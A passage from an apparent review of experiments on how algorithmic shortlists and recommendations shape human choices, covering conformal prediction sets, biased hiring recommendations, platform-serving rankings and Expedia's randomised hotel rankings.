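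In the radiology experiment, the ranked list did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy even on cases in their own field. Those who saw the list were 3.7 points more accurate than those without help, while those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 13 points more accurate. Checking the model's argument seems to have been more useful to these specialists than choosing from more diagnoses, though again the model was not equally accurate in both formats.

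Employers cannot use years of service to identify the people who are best at checking a list. White and colleagues found no relationship between length of employment and accuracy among passport staff, whose individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. They recommend selecting staff by testing them on lists like those they will see at work.

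## Experiments that restrict people to an algorithm's set

The doctors in the last section could write down a diagnosis that the software had left out, but a few experiments have restricted people to the algorithm's set, as the theoretical models do. Most of this work comes from Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. In their image-labelling experiments, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) supplies a set of possible answers, and the person must choose one of them. They build the sets with conformal prediction, a method for making sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability.

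### How conformal prediction builds a set

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into 16 kinds of object, and a designer wants sets that contain the right answer 80% of the time. The designer first runs the classifier on nine calibration examples, which are photographs with known answers. The classifier might give the right answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each photograph's score is one minus this probability, so a higher score means a worse mistake.

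The designer then puts the scores in order, from smallest to largest, and takes as the cut-off the score in place

(m + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where m is the number of calibration examples and α is the acceptable failure rate. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. The set for a new photograph contains every label with a score of 0.70 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.30.

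| Classifier's probabilities for a new photograph | Set |
|---|---|
| Truck 0.92, car 0.05, others 0.03 | Truck |
| Cat 0.50, dog 0.35, bear 0.10, others 0.05 | Cat, dog |
| Oven 0.28, clock 0.26, chair 0.24, others 0.22 | Empty |

The set is short when the classifier gives one label a high probability and usually longer when it gives several labels similar probabilities. If the set is empty, the experimenters let the person choose from all 16 labels.

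The method works because the right answer for a new photograph also has a score, which is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among the nine old scores. In eight of those positions it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the right answer 80% of the time. This holds however bad the classifier is, but only if the new photographs come from the same source as the old ones.

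The 80% is also an average over possible sets of calibration examples. The true rate for a particular cut-off has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points with nine examples and under four with 120.

### Simulated people

In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for the cut-off that would make people most accurate, instead of aiming for a fixed probability, such as 95%, that the set contains the right answer. Shorter sets omit the right answer more often, but longer ones leave more room for human error.

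The researchers used 10,000 photographs in ten categories, each of which about 50 people had already labelled without help. They calculated what people would choose from a set, rather than testing it, by assuming that removing options leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. For example, if people shown a cat say "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time, they are assumed to choose "cat" from a set of those two 78% of the time (70/90).

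People alone were right 94.7% of the time. The table gives the simulated results for three classifiers.

| Classifier | Classifier alone | Person with the best fixed-length list | Person with conformal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 92.8% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| PreResNet-110 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| DenseNet | 96.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

The sets removed about 80% of people's errors. Straitouri and colleagues also simulated a pessimistic case in which narrowing the options helped people only when the right answer was the only one left. The simulated people still did better than they would have alone, because many sets contained only the right answer. Some of the benefit therefore comes from letting the classifier decide the easy cases.

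### A test with 2,751 people

The main human experiment is in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023). The researchers recruited 2,751 people online to label 1,200 photographs, distorted with visual noise, as one of 16 kinds of object. The sets ranged from a single label to all 16. The researchers collected 194,407 choices, covering every set the method could produce for each photograph, so they could work out how accurate people would be with any cut-off used to build the sets.

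People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%. With a well-chosen cut-off, people who had to choose from the classifier's sets did better than either. Except on the easiest photographs, they were more accurate with smaller sets, as long as the set included the right answer.

De Toni and colleagues used the same collection of photographs to estimate the gain at four levels of distortion. They again simulated the choices from people's unaided answers. The last column uses their own method, which accounts for which answers people tend to confuse.

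| Distortion | Person alone | Classifier alone | With conformal sets | With De Toni and colleagues' sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Low | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| High | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Highest | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The human experiment used the third level. These gains are far larger than the 2.8 points in the three-diagnosis model, partly because there are more options and the length of the set can vary. They are also somewhat inflated, because the conformal results use whichever cut-off performed best. Straitouri and colleagues found that simulated choices of this kind followed the same trend as real ones but did not match them exactly.

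De Toni and colleagues' sets did better because they made the right answer easier to recognise, as Song and colleagues' theory would predict. In a separate simulation with artificial data, these sets were larger overall than conformal sets, but they paired the right answer with the one people most often mistook for it only a third to a half as often.

### Should people be free to leave the set?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested a lenient version, which added an "Other" option for choosing a label outside the set. People were less accurate with this version at every cut-off that worked reasonably well, even though it let them correct the classifier's omissions.

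If the sets contain the right answer for 95 out of 100 photographs, choosing an answer outside the set can be correct for at most five, and only if the person recognises an object that the classifier missed. For the other 95, it is always a mistake. People who are free to leave the set therefore need to be good at telling when the classifier has failed. The strict version removes that difficulty by making them choose from the set.

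Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing two counts from the lenient version. People chose a right answer outside the set less often than they chose a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. This comparison overstates the harm of letting people choose outside the set, because some of those wrong answers were also in the set, so people could have chosen them under the strict rule too. The difference in overall accuracy between the two versions is better evidence of that harm.

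The result depends on the sets rarely omitting the right answer. Under the strict rule, people cannot be right more often than the set contains the right answer, except when an empty set lets them choose freely. The diagnostic software in the last section listed the correct diagnosis only half the time in actual use, so doctors who had to choose from its lists could be right at most half the time. The students in the breathlessness experiment found 43% of the correct diagnoses that their list omitted, and a strict rule would have reduced this to zero.

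The participants in the photograph experiment were also not specialists, and they saw the same picture the classifier was given. A doctor who has talked to the patient may have a better reason than they did to reject a set. Even the 2022 paper, which argues for strict sets, accepts that experts may need to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends the strict rule to several experts. Its method favours experts who would tend to choose an answer from the set even without seeing it. This makes sense if the set usually contains the correct answer, but it could pass over the experts who are best at noticing what the classifier has missed.

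### Counting the people whom a set makes wrong

A strict set can raise average accuracy and still cause some people to make mistakes they would have avoided alone. Straitouri and colleagues call this counterfactual harm and estimate it from people's unaided answers.

The following invented example shows how the estimate works for 100 photographs.

| | Set contains the right answer | Set omits it |
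|---|---|---|
| Person right alone | 73 | 4 |
| Person wrong alone | 21 | 2 |

The stronger of their two assumptions is that a smaller set never leads someone to a wrong answer if it still contains the right one. The 73 people in the top left would therefore still be right. Only the four in the top right would be harmed, so the harm rate is 4%.

The data from the 2,751 people broadly support the weaker assumption, which concerns average success rates, but this assumption gives only a range for harm. On the 94 photographs in the left column, people would make at most 21 mistakes with the set, the same number as without it. But those mistakes might all come from people who would have been right without the set, so harm could be from 4% to 25%.

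The upper limit is too loose to be of much use. A set of all 16 labels cannot harm anyone, but the formula gives it an upper limit of 23%, the share of people who were wrong on their own. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the upper and lower limits is often large.

Under the stronger assumption, a designer can set a maximum rate of harm and choose a cut-off that stays within it. The method counts the calibration cases in which the person answered correctly without the set but the set omits the right answer. It adds one to this count as a safety margin and divides by the number of calibration cases plus one. With 199 cases and a limit of 5%, a cut-off is acceptable if it produces at most nine harmful cases, since (9 + 1)/200 = 5%.

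Straitouri and colleagues applied this to five classifiers, using 145 people's unaided answers to the distorted photographs and the real choices of the 2,751 people who used one of those classifiers. Every cut-off that removed options caused some harm. On the highly distorted photographs, the most accurate systems exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so keeping to that limit would mean accepting lower accuracy. On the clearer photographs, accuracy hardly conflicted with limiting harm.

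A low harm limit is not always better for the people who use the system, because it can rule out a shortlist that corrects more mistakes than it causes. In the three-diagnosis model, a strict limit would have ruled out the shortlist, which made the doctor wrong in 6.0% of cases but corrected her in 8.8%. Whether such a trade is acceptable depends on who bears the mistakes. Straitouri and colleagues point out that an average limit could hide large differences between demographic groups, and that their measure treats every wrong answer as equally bad.

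### Fighting a simulated wildfire

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested restricted sets in a game where each choice affects the next, whereas labelling a photograph takes a single decision. A fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles, and the player puts out one burning tile at a time. The score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end. The 1,600 participants played ten games each.

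An AI agent trained on the game gave every burning tile a value, which the system rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Players could choose only tiles with values close enough to the highest, so the number of options changed with the state of the fire. The designer set the permitted gap, called ε, and the system added a little randomness. At ε = 0 players could usually choose only the highest-valued tile, and at ε = 1 they could choose any burning tile.

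Players did best when ε was about 0.1. They did 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% better than the agent alone. The measure is roughly the number of tiles lost, so a group that lost 40 tiles unaided would lose about 28 with the restriction.

By the same figures, the agent alone would lose about 29 tiles. It would therefore achieve nearly all the improvement over unaided play, and human choice saved less than one more tile. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the researchers appear to have chosen the best range of ε from the same games they used to measure its advantage, which tends to exaggerate a small gain.

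Straitouri and colleagues say that their method ensures average performance at least as good as that of the person or the agent alone. This holds because the range of ε includes both extremes, so a designer who finds the best setting can always fall back on one of them. The guarantee does not establish how much the human will add. The experiment also had no lenient version, in which players could override the restriction, so it does not show whether that option would have helped or hurt them.

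### When longer sets do not help

The most prominent conflicting result is in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 600 people each labeled 16 photographs, with 1,000 possible labels. One group had no help and labeled about seven correctly on average. The other groups saw either the classifier's top answer, its top ten, or a conformal set designed to contain the right answer 95% of the time. Everyone could choose any label.

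On ordinary photographs, people who saw conformal sets were no more accurate than those who saw the top answer or the top ten, and were sometimes less accurate. The sets had some advantage on photographs the researchers had corrupted with effects such as blur, snow or frost. The table describes the 80 photographs, ten in each row. "Easy" and "hard" refer to difficulty for the classifier.

| Photographs | Average set size | Right answer in the set | Right answer in the top ten |
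|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, easy, smaller sets | 2.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary, easy, larger sets | 19.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | 90% | 100% |
| Ordinary, hard, larger sets | 51.5 | 90% | 90% |
| Corrupted, easy, smaller sets | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted, easy, larger sets | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 90% | 60% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 90% | 20% |

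On ordinary photographs, the top ten labels contained the right answer at least as often as the set did, and the set was sometimes much longer. On hard corrupted photographs, when the set was large, it still included the right answer but the top ten usually did not. People apparently gained something even from searching through dozens of labels. The sets included the right answer at a high rate even though the method's guarantee does not apply to corrupted images, which differ from the calibration examples. In other selections of corrupted photographs, the sets included it about 80% of the time.

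This does not contradict the finding that strict sets help, because Zhang and colleagues did not restrict people to the sets. They also compared the sets with other forms of advice, used a fixed 95% target instead of looking for the most helpful cut-off, and had 1,000 labels instead of 16. Their result suggests that a high chance of including the right answer is a poor goal by itself if it produces very long lists.

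Results also depend on what conformal sets are compared with. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial comparing conformal sets with fixed-size sets. Both kinds had the same guaranteed chance of containing the right answer, and people were more accurate with the conformal sets. Zhang and colleagues' top-ten list had no such guarantee, but on ordinary photographs it included the right answer just as often without becoming unwieldy. It also showed the classifier's confidence in each answer.

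People who are free to choose outside a set must also decide how to use it, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory does not settle how best to do so. A doctor who knows that 95% of sets contain the right answer still doesn't know how likely each diagnosis on her list is, or how much evidence she should need before rejecting them all. The second question doesn't arise under the strict rule, which requires her to choose from the list.

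### Choices without a right answer

In all these tasks, the person and the algorithm shared a goal. Conformal prediction also needs calibration examples with known right answers, which a film service does not have. The service could use its customers' past choices instead, but people sometimes choose films they end up disliking, and they can choose only from what the service offered. The resulting sets would reliably contain what people tend to pick, which may not be what they would like best.

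The average guarantee is also riskier when tastes differ. If 1% of customers share an unusual favourite, as Bob's group did in the earlier example, a service could leave it out every time and still include 95% of all customers' favourites. Zhang and colleagues mention versions of conformal prediction that give a separate guarantee for each possible answer. These could protect Bob's group but would probably make the lists longer.

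Counterfactual harm is harder to measure when people choose a film than when they label a photograph, because a researcher can check whether an unaided label was correct but not whether an unaided choice of film was right. The loss is also a matter of degree, since someone who cannot have her favourite film may enjoy her second choice almost as much. None of these experiments used an algorithm whose preferences differed from the person's, so they provide evidence about noise but not about misalignment.

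## Experiments in hiring and shopping: biased lists and recommenders with other goals

A hiring tool may favour one race or gender for reasons an employer should reject, and a shop's ranking may favour whatever costs the shop least. Both are forms of misalignment. In theory, a few kinds of misalignment help the chooser, but those in the following experiments were not designed to do so.

### Changing who is on the slate

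Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, tested how the gender mix of a shortlist affects who gets picked. They recruited more than 4,900 people online. Each person saw eight fictional candidates for one of 14 professions and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers wrote profiles with similar education and experience, gave each one a man's or a woman's name at random, and shuffled the order. Women made up a quarter, half or three-quarters of the shortlist, and 100 people saw each mix for each profession.

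For seven professions, including plumbers, neurologists and software engineers, the share of women picked did not differ significantly from the share on any of the three slates. Women therefore received about a quarter of the recommendations from one slate and three-quarters from another. Peng and colleagues call these decisions unbiased because they define bias as a departure from the slate's gender mix. By that definition, an unbiased chooser fully reproduces any skew in the shortlist. Only 3.5% of plumbers are women, so about three-quarters of eight-person slates drawn at random from the workforce would contain no women.

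On balanced slates, the picks departed significantly from what chance would produce in four professions. The table shows these and two others for comparison.

| Profession | Women in the workforce | Women in the top four | Women as first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% | 46% |
| Software engineer | 19.3% | 53% | 47% |
| Urologist | 8.7% | 47% | 53% |
| Dermatologist | 48.9% | 45% | 45% |
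| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57.0% | 60% | 59% |
| Nanny | 94.0% | 58% | 53% |

The preference for women as obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies came mainly from female participants, and changing the mix of men and women on the slate did not remove it. The evidence of bias against female urologists is much weaker. It depends almost entirely on six of the 100 participants, who each chose four men, when one or two participants would be expected to do so by chance.

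Many participants said a friend would prefer a female doctor for women's health. That could be a reasonable guess, so choices that differ from the slate's mix are not always mistakes.

Peng and colleagues report that the biases disappear when they count only first choices, and they suggest that people use more objective criteria for their top candidate. But counting only first choices barely changes the share of women for obstetrician-gynaecologists (60% and 59%) and does not change it for dermatologists. One choice per person provides less data than four, so a preference of the same size is harder to detect. An employer making a single hire might be just as biased as one choosing four.

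By 2019, LinkedIn's recruiting tool was adjusting each page of results to match the gender mix of all the profiles that fitted the search. The experiment suggests that such adjustments would also change the gender mix of the final picks in most professions. It does not show how people would choose if the candidates also differed in quality.

### Recommendations that favour one race

A biased recommendation can also change a person's choice when they can see every candidate. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people online to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Each set contained two White men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), all with equally good work histories. Names and club memberships indicated race. The fifth candidate was unqualified and served as an attention check.

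Participants had four minutes for each set. They chose once without help and then three times with recommendations that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from an AI system. The recommendations were neutral in one round, moderately biased in another, and severely biased in the third. The moderate level was based on how real language models ranked similar CVs. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

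People had to choose three candidates, so they could not divide the places evenly between the two groups. The main measure was how often White men were the majority of those chosen.

| Recommendations | White majority, high-paid jobs | White majority, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White men | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour White men | 90% | 85% |
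| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

The moderately biased recommendations favoured one group about three-quarters of the time, and people chose that group at almost the same rate. People fell significantly short of following the recommendations completely only when the bias was severe.

A White majority here means two White men and one other candidate, so the 90% figure corresponds to a rise in the White candidates' share of interview places from 50% to 63%. Each White man had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others had 55%, a gap of 40 percentage points between equally qualified people. Without recommendations, everyone had about a 75% chance.

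The experiment also cannot show whether people would have passed over a clearly better candidate to follow the advice. The qualified candidates were equally qualified, so people may have used the advice to break a tie. Participants were also not always attentive, since they picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of trials, although the system never recommended him. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials and others affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 trials.

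Recognising poor advice did not reliably protect people from it. Participants who said afterwards that the recommendations were poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority for high-paid jobs when the recommendations were severely biased towards the other group. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. These comparisons were exploratory, and people's opinions of the advice may have depended on how they had just used it.

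*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which 260 people saw recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates. Wilson and colleagues say that these participants relied on the advice less when they noticed the bias. Noticing the bias may therefore weaken its effect without removing it.

None of this evidence comes from recruiters doing their jobs. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get because of privacy concerns.

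### When the same advice is useful and biased

Real hiring software would probably give some good advice along with the biased advice, and people cannot easily take one without the other. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, using real biographies from the web. Participants saw eight biographies at a time, four from one occupation and four from another that is easy to confuse with it, such as surgeon and physician, and had to pick the four from the named occupation. Each group of four contained two men and two women. Unlike in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, there was a right answer.

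Some people worked alone. Others saw four recommendations chosen by a neural network, by a simpler model that scores individual words, or at random. The results are averages over the six occupations.

| Source of advice | Advice alone was right | Person with advice was right | Person agreed with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.5% | – |
| Random | 50.2% | 56.5% | 61.6% |
| Neural network | 85.2% | 65.7% | 62.0% |
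| Word-based model | 82.8% | 71.5% | 76.0% |

People alone did only slightly better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Both models improved their choices, but people would have done better still by accepting every recommendation.

People followed the random advice to some extent, although it hardly changed their average accuracy. The figures imply that they were right about 75% of the time when the advice was right and 38% of the time when it was wrong. The gains and losses cancelled out because half of the advice happened to be correct.

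Peng and colleagues measured gender bias by comparing how often people correctly picked women and men. The word-based model alone found male surgeons 16 percentage points more often than female surgeons. People's own gap was 6 points without help and 16 points when they used this model. For paralegals, the gap favoured women by 9 points without help and 15 points with the word-based model. With the neural network, neither gap was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the neural network reduced bias and that the word-based model seemed to add to it.

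The evidence for that contrast is mixed. Random advice also came with a larger gap for surgeons, 13 points, though random selection has no built-in preference for men, so a change of that size can occur without a biased model. The paper states that the neural network had no significant bias of its own, but its results table marks significant gaps for paralegals, physicians and surgeons.

It is also unclear why people agreed with the word-based model more. Peng and colleagues suggest that its reasoning is easier to understand, but participants saw its picks without any explanation. The model's mistakes may have looked more convincing, for example because the same words misled both the model and the reader. People choosing without help matched the two models' picks about equally often overall, but they may not have matched the wrong picks equally often.

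### Does a warning help?

An employer could respond by telling staff that the software makes mistakes. In the election experiments described earlier, a warning reduced the effect of biased search results but did not eliminate it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (*Check the box!*, 2023) tested warnings in a hiring task with 93 people, most of them psychology students in Austria. Each participant used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the researchers had set the dashboard to overrate two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrate one because it did not recognise an academic title.

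One group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information before deciding. A third group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it. The table gives the average number of correct picks out of five.

| Instructions | Marketing job | Branch manager job |
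|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The differences were not statistically significant for either job. The warning did increase checking on some measures. For the first job, warned participants opened about 15 detailed pages on average, compared with 8 in the basic group. The warning also made them more satisfied with their decisions (4.26 compared with 3.72 on a five-point scale) without clearly improving those decisions. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or accuracy.

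People who checked more chose better applicants, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 for the pages that gave details of an applicant. Checking may not have caused the better choices, because conscientious people may both open more pages and judge applicants better. Kupfer and colleagues recommend warnings as a way to improve decisions, but their results don't fully support this.

The test may also have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since all the groups averaged more than four correct picks out of five. With only about 30 people per group, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Every group had the dashboard, so the experiment cannot show how much harm the planted errors did.

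Wilson and colleagues tried a different remedy, an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. People who took the test before choosing candidates picked those who went against the stereotype up to 13 percentage points more often. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and people's scores did not predict their choices. If the test works at all, it may work just by reminding people of stereotypes, which would be easier to do in other ways.

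### A ranking that serves the shop

Shopping choices usually have no right answer, so one way to study bad recommendations is to recommend something almost anyone would consider worse. In *Algorithm Overdependence*, Banker and Khetani (2019) report five experiments in which consumers often accepted inferior recommendations. The researchers attribute this to consumers' belief that algorithms have more expertise.

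In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) instead measured each person's preferences first and built the rankings from them. The options were lotteries with prizes of $10, $5 and nothing. Schleef compares the lotteries to products with different spreads of customer ratings. A cautious shopper might prefer a product with steady four-star reviews to one with a mix of five-star and one-star reviews.

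The 284 American participants first said how large a sure payment would have to be before they preferred it to a 50% chance of $10. Someone who answers $5 is neutral about risk, someone who gives a lower answer is cautious, and someone who gives a higher one enjoys risk. Schleef then assumed that a prize of x dollars is worth x^a to the person and chose a to fit the answer. For someone who answered $4, a is about 0.76.

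In each round, an algorithm selected ten of 20 lotteries and displayed them in order, and the participant picked one. Each participant did ten rounds with an algorithm that served the user and ten with one that also served an imaginary platform, in random order. Schleef labelled the algorithms only "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" and did not tell participants what either was designed to do. Bonuses depended on the outcome of a randomly selected part of the experiment, so the choices involved real money.

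The user's algorithm ranked lotteries by their expected value to that person. The platform's algorithm used the score

E[(x/10)^a] − E[x]/10

where the first term is the lottery's value to the person and the second is its cost to the platform, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With these three prizes, the score simplifies to

P($5) × (0.5^a − 0.5)

The platform's algorithm does not use the chances of winning $10 or of winning nothing. It ranks lotteries by their chance of paying $5, from highest to lowest for cautious people and from lowest to highest for people who enjoy risk. The table shows how both algorithms rank three invented lotteries for the person who answered $4.

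| Chance of $10 / $5 / nothing | Average payout | Worth to this person | Platform's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 50% / 10% | $6.50 | $6.19 | 0.046 |
| 5% / 90% / 5% | $5.00 | $4.90 | 0.083 |
| 10% / 50% / 40% | $3.50 | $2.94 | 0.046 |

The user's algorithm would put the lotteries in the order shown. The platform's algorithm puts the middle one first because it is the safest, and ranks the other two equally, although the user values one more than twice as much as the other. Schleef describes the platform's algorithm as favouring lotteries that people value but that cost little. In effect, it ranks lotteries by how well they suit a person's attitude to risk, regardless of how generous they otherwise are.

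### What people chose from the two lists

Participants picked the first lottery on the list 44.6% of the time with the user's algorithm and 21.3% with the platform's. With the platform's algorithm, they also chose about two places further down on average. They had therefore noticed, without being told, that the top of that list was less useful. They could read the exact odds of every lottery, whereas shoppers often have to guess how good a product is.

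Going further down the list did not fully protect them. The next table, calculated from Schleef's regression coefficients, shows how much less their chosen lotteries were worth with the platform's algorithm.

| Sure payment preferred to a 50% chance of $10 | Loss in average payout | Loss in worth to the person |
|---|---|---|
| $3 (cautious) | $0.32 | $0.21 |
| $5 (neutral) | $0.70 | $0.57 |
| $7 (enjoys risk) | $1.03 | $0.50 |

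With the user's algorithm, someone neutral about risk chose lotteries that paid about $6 on average, so a loss of 70 cents is almost 12%. Cautious people lost less. The second column of losses accounts for the possibility that a safer or riskier lottery may suit someone even if it pays less on average.

A risk-neutral person values a lottery at its average payout, so the two losses in the middle row should be equal. They differ because Schleef fitted a simple curve across all participants, and the difference is a sign that the individual figures are approximate.

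They also depend on a single question about risk. Even when the algorithm ranked the best lottery for each person first, people chose a different one more than half the time. Some of those choices were presumably mistakes, but others may have been sensible choices by people whose preferences the question had measured badly.

The platform's algorithm changed both which ten lotteries were on the list and their order, so the losses combine the effects of both changes. Nobody chose from all 20 lotteries without an algorithm, so the experiment shows that the platform's list was worse than the user's list, but not whether it was worse than having no list.

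### Letting people choose their algorithm

Some people have proposed that large platforms should let users choose who ranks their results. Participants in Schleef's experiment could do this after the first 20 rounds. They received $1 and a slider that set the probability of getting each algorithm for ten more rounds. Leaving the slider at 50–50 was free, and moving it cost two cents per percentage point in either direction.

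On average, people paid 14 cents for the user's algorithm, which was significantly more than nothing. Fourteen cents raises the chance of getting it from 50% to 57%. Only one of the last ten rounds could count towards the bonus, and a better list was worth perhaps 60 or 70 cents in that round, so seven extra percentage points were worth four or five cents. At these prices, the option to choose made people slightly poorer on average. (The average amount spent was higher than 14 cents if anyone paid for the platform's algorithm, because Schleef counts those payments as negative.)

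Schleef had set the price higher than the amount anyone could expect to gain by paying it. People might still have paid to save time or effort, but they took about as long with either algorithm, 17.9 seconds per round with the user's and 18.1 with the platform's.

Payments had little to do with what people stood to gain. Together, each person's gain from the better algorithm, the time they saved and the order in which they saw the two algorithms explained only about 3% of the variation in payments. The average payment was highest, at nearly 40 cents, among the people who most enjoyed risk, and close to zero among the most cautious. People seem to have formed a rough impression that one list was better without working out how much better it was for them.

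Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithm may not be enough to protect consumers. That warning is reasonable, but a free setting on a website would be a different test, because even someone with only a vague preference for the better list could select it. Schleef left the last ten rounds out of the analysis because people had partly chosen which algorithm they got, so the results do not show whether anyone picked better lotteries after choosing an algorithm.

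Recommendations can still be valuable. Schleef cites an experiment by Chen, Wu and Zhong in which people choosing between two lotteries made better and faster decisions with recommendations, and were willing to pay for them.

### When a recommendation changes what people like

Schleef's method assumes that a person's preferences stay the same while she uses the algorithm. But if a film service persuades Alice that she likes comedies, and she then chooses one, her earlier preference for horror no longer shows that she has made a mistake.

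*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) describes three laboratory experiments on this problem. In two of them, people rated a television programme right after watching it, having seen a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them. Their own ratings moved towards the displayed one, in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted it. The third experiment examined this effect within individual viewers.

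The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which should not have mattered if they were just repeating a number they had recently seen. They seem to have treated the rating as information about their own taste. This is odd for a programme they had just watched, but perhaps less so if they had no strong opinion of it.

People spend no money when they rate a programme, so they might report liking it more without feeling any different. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, a later set of experiments led by Gediminas Adomavicius, measured how much people would pay for digital songs. Participants saw between one and five stars beside a song and believed the system had calculated them from their past preferences. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the stars at random, but people still offered more for songs with more stars.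 Adding errors to a real system's recommendations had a similar effect.

The researchers' own article, reposted by Low (2018), reports that each extra star raised the price people would pay by an average of 12% to 17%. The Carlson School of Management, where Adomavicius works, puts the increase at 10% to 15%. By either estimate, a shop that showed a song with two stars too many could expect people to offer at least 20% more for it.

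People who do not know a song have good reason to rely on a rating that they believe reflects their taste. The third experiment therefore made everyone listen to a sample immediately before naming a price, but the ratings still affected the prices. The sample cannot have removed all doubt, since it may not tell a person how much she will enjoy the song by the 20th listen. Still, the result suggests that more information about a product does not fully protect people from a misleading recommendation.

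The experiments measured ratings and prices, which cannot show whether the stars made people enjoy the songs more. If they did, the higher price might be fair, and a researcher who compared people's choices with their earlier preferences would overstate the harm. If the stars changed only what people were willing to pay, those people would be overpaying.

The same effect could make a recommender system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a service predicts that Alice will give a comedy four stars and shows her the prediction. She would otherwise have given it three, but she gives it three and a half. The service's error appears to be half a star instead of a whole one, and her rating leads it to overestimate how much she likes comedies. Its next shortlist may contain more of them.

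*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) examines whether displaying predicted ratings differently could reduce the distortion in users' own ratings. A service could measure this distortion directly by hiding its predictions from a random sample of users and comparing their ratings with everyone else's.

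## Evidence from systems in use: field experiments and natural accidents

Most people in the experiments so far knew they were in a study, and few were choosing anything they needed. Travel sites and online shops record millions of real choices, but these records do not show how much a higher position itself helps an option, because the sites rank better options higher.

Suppose travellers click hotel A 20% of the time and hotel B 5% of the time, wherever the two appear. A travel site always puts A first and B tenth. Moving B to the top would not change its click rate, but an analyst might expect a gain of 15 percentage points, because the click rate in the site's log is 20% in first place and 5% in tenth. More data would not correct the mistake, because the order never changes. Comparing only hotels with the same price and star rating would help, but the site may rank on information the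 analyst doesn't have.

If the site shuffled the hotels, A and B would each appear in each position half the time, and both positions would have a click rate of 12.5%. The analyst would then correctly conclude that position made no difference. An accidental fault can serve the same purpose if it changes what people see for reasons unrelated to the merits of the options.

### Hotels in random order

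Expedia, an online travel agent, ran an experiment in which it showed some travellers hotels in random order, and released the data for a competition to improve its ranking. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used these data to separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality. The data cover 166,036 searches between November 2012 and June 2013. About a third of the searches returned hotels in random order, which travellers presumably took for Expedia's usual ranking.

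The estimates in the table come from the longer dissertation version, Ursu (2016), and adjust for price, stars, reviews and location. Each figure is the advantage, in percentage points, over hotels ranked 21st or lower.

| Place on the page | Random order: clicks | Random order: bookings after a click | Expedia's order: clicks | Expedia's order: bookings after a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.2 | 0.0 | +8.9 | +4.8 |
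| 6–10 | +2.7 | −0.1 | +3.5 | +0.6 |
| 11–15 | +1.4 | −0.1 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| 16–20 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.9 | −2.5 |

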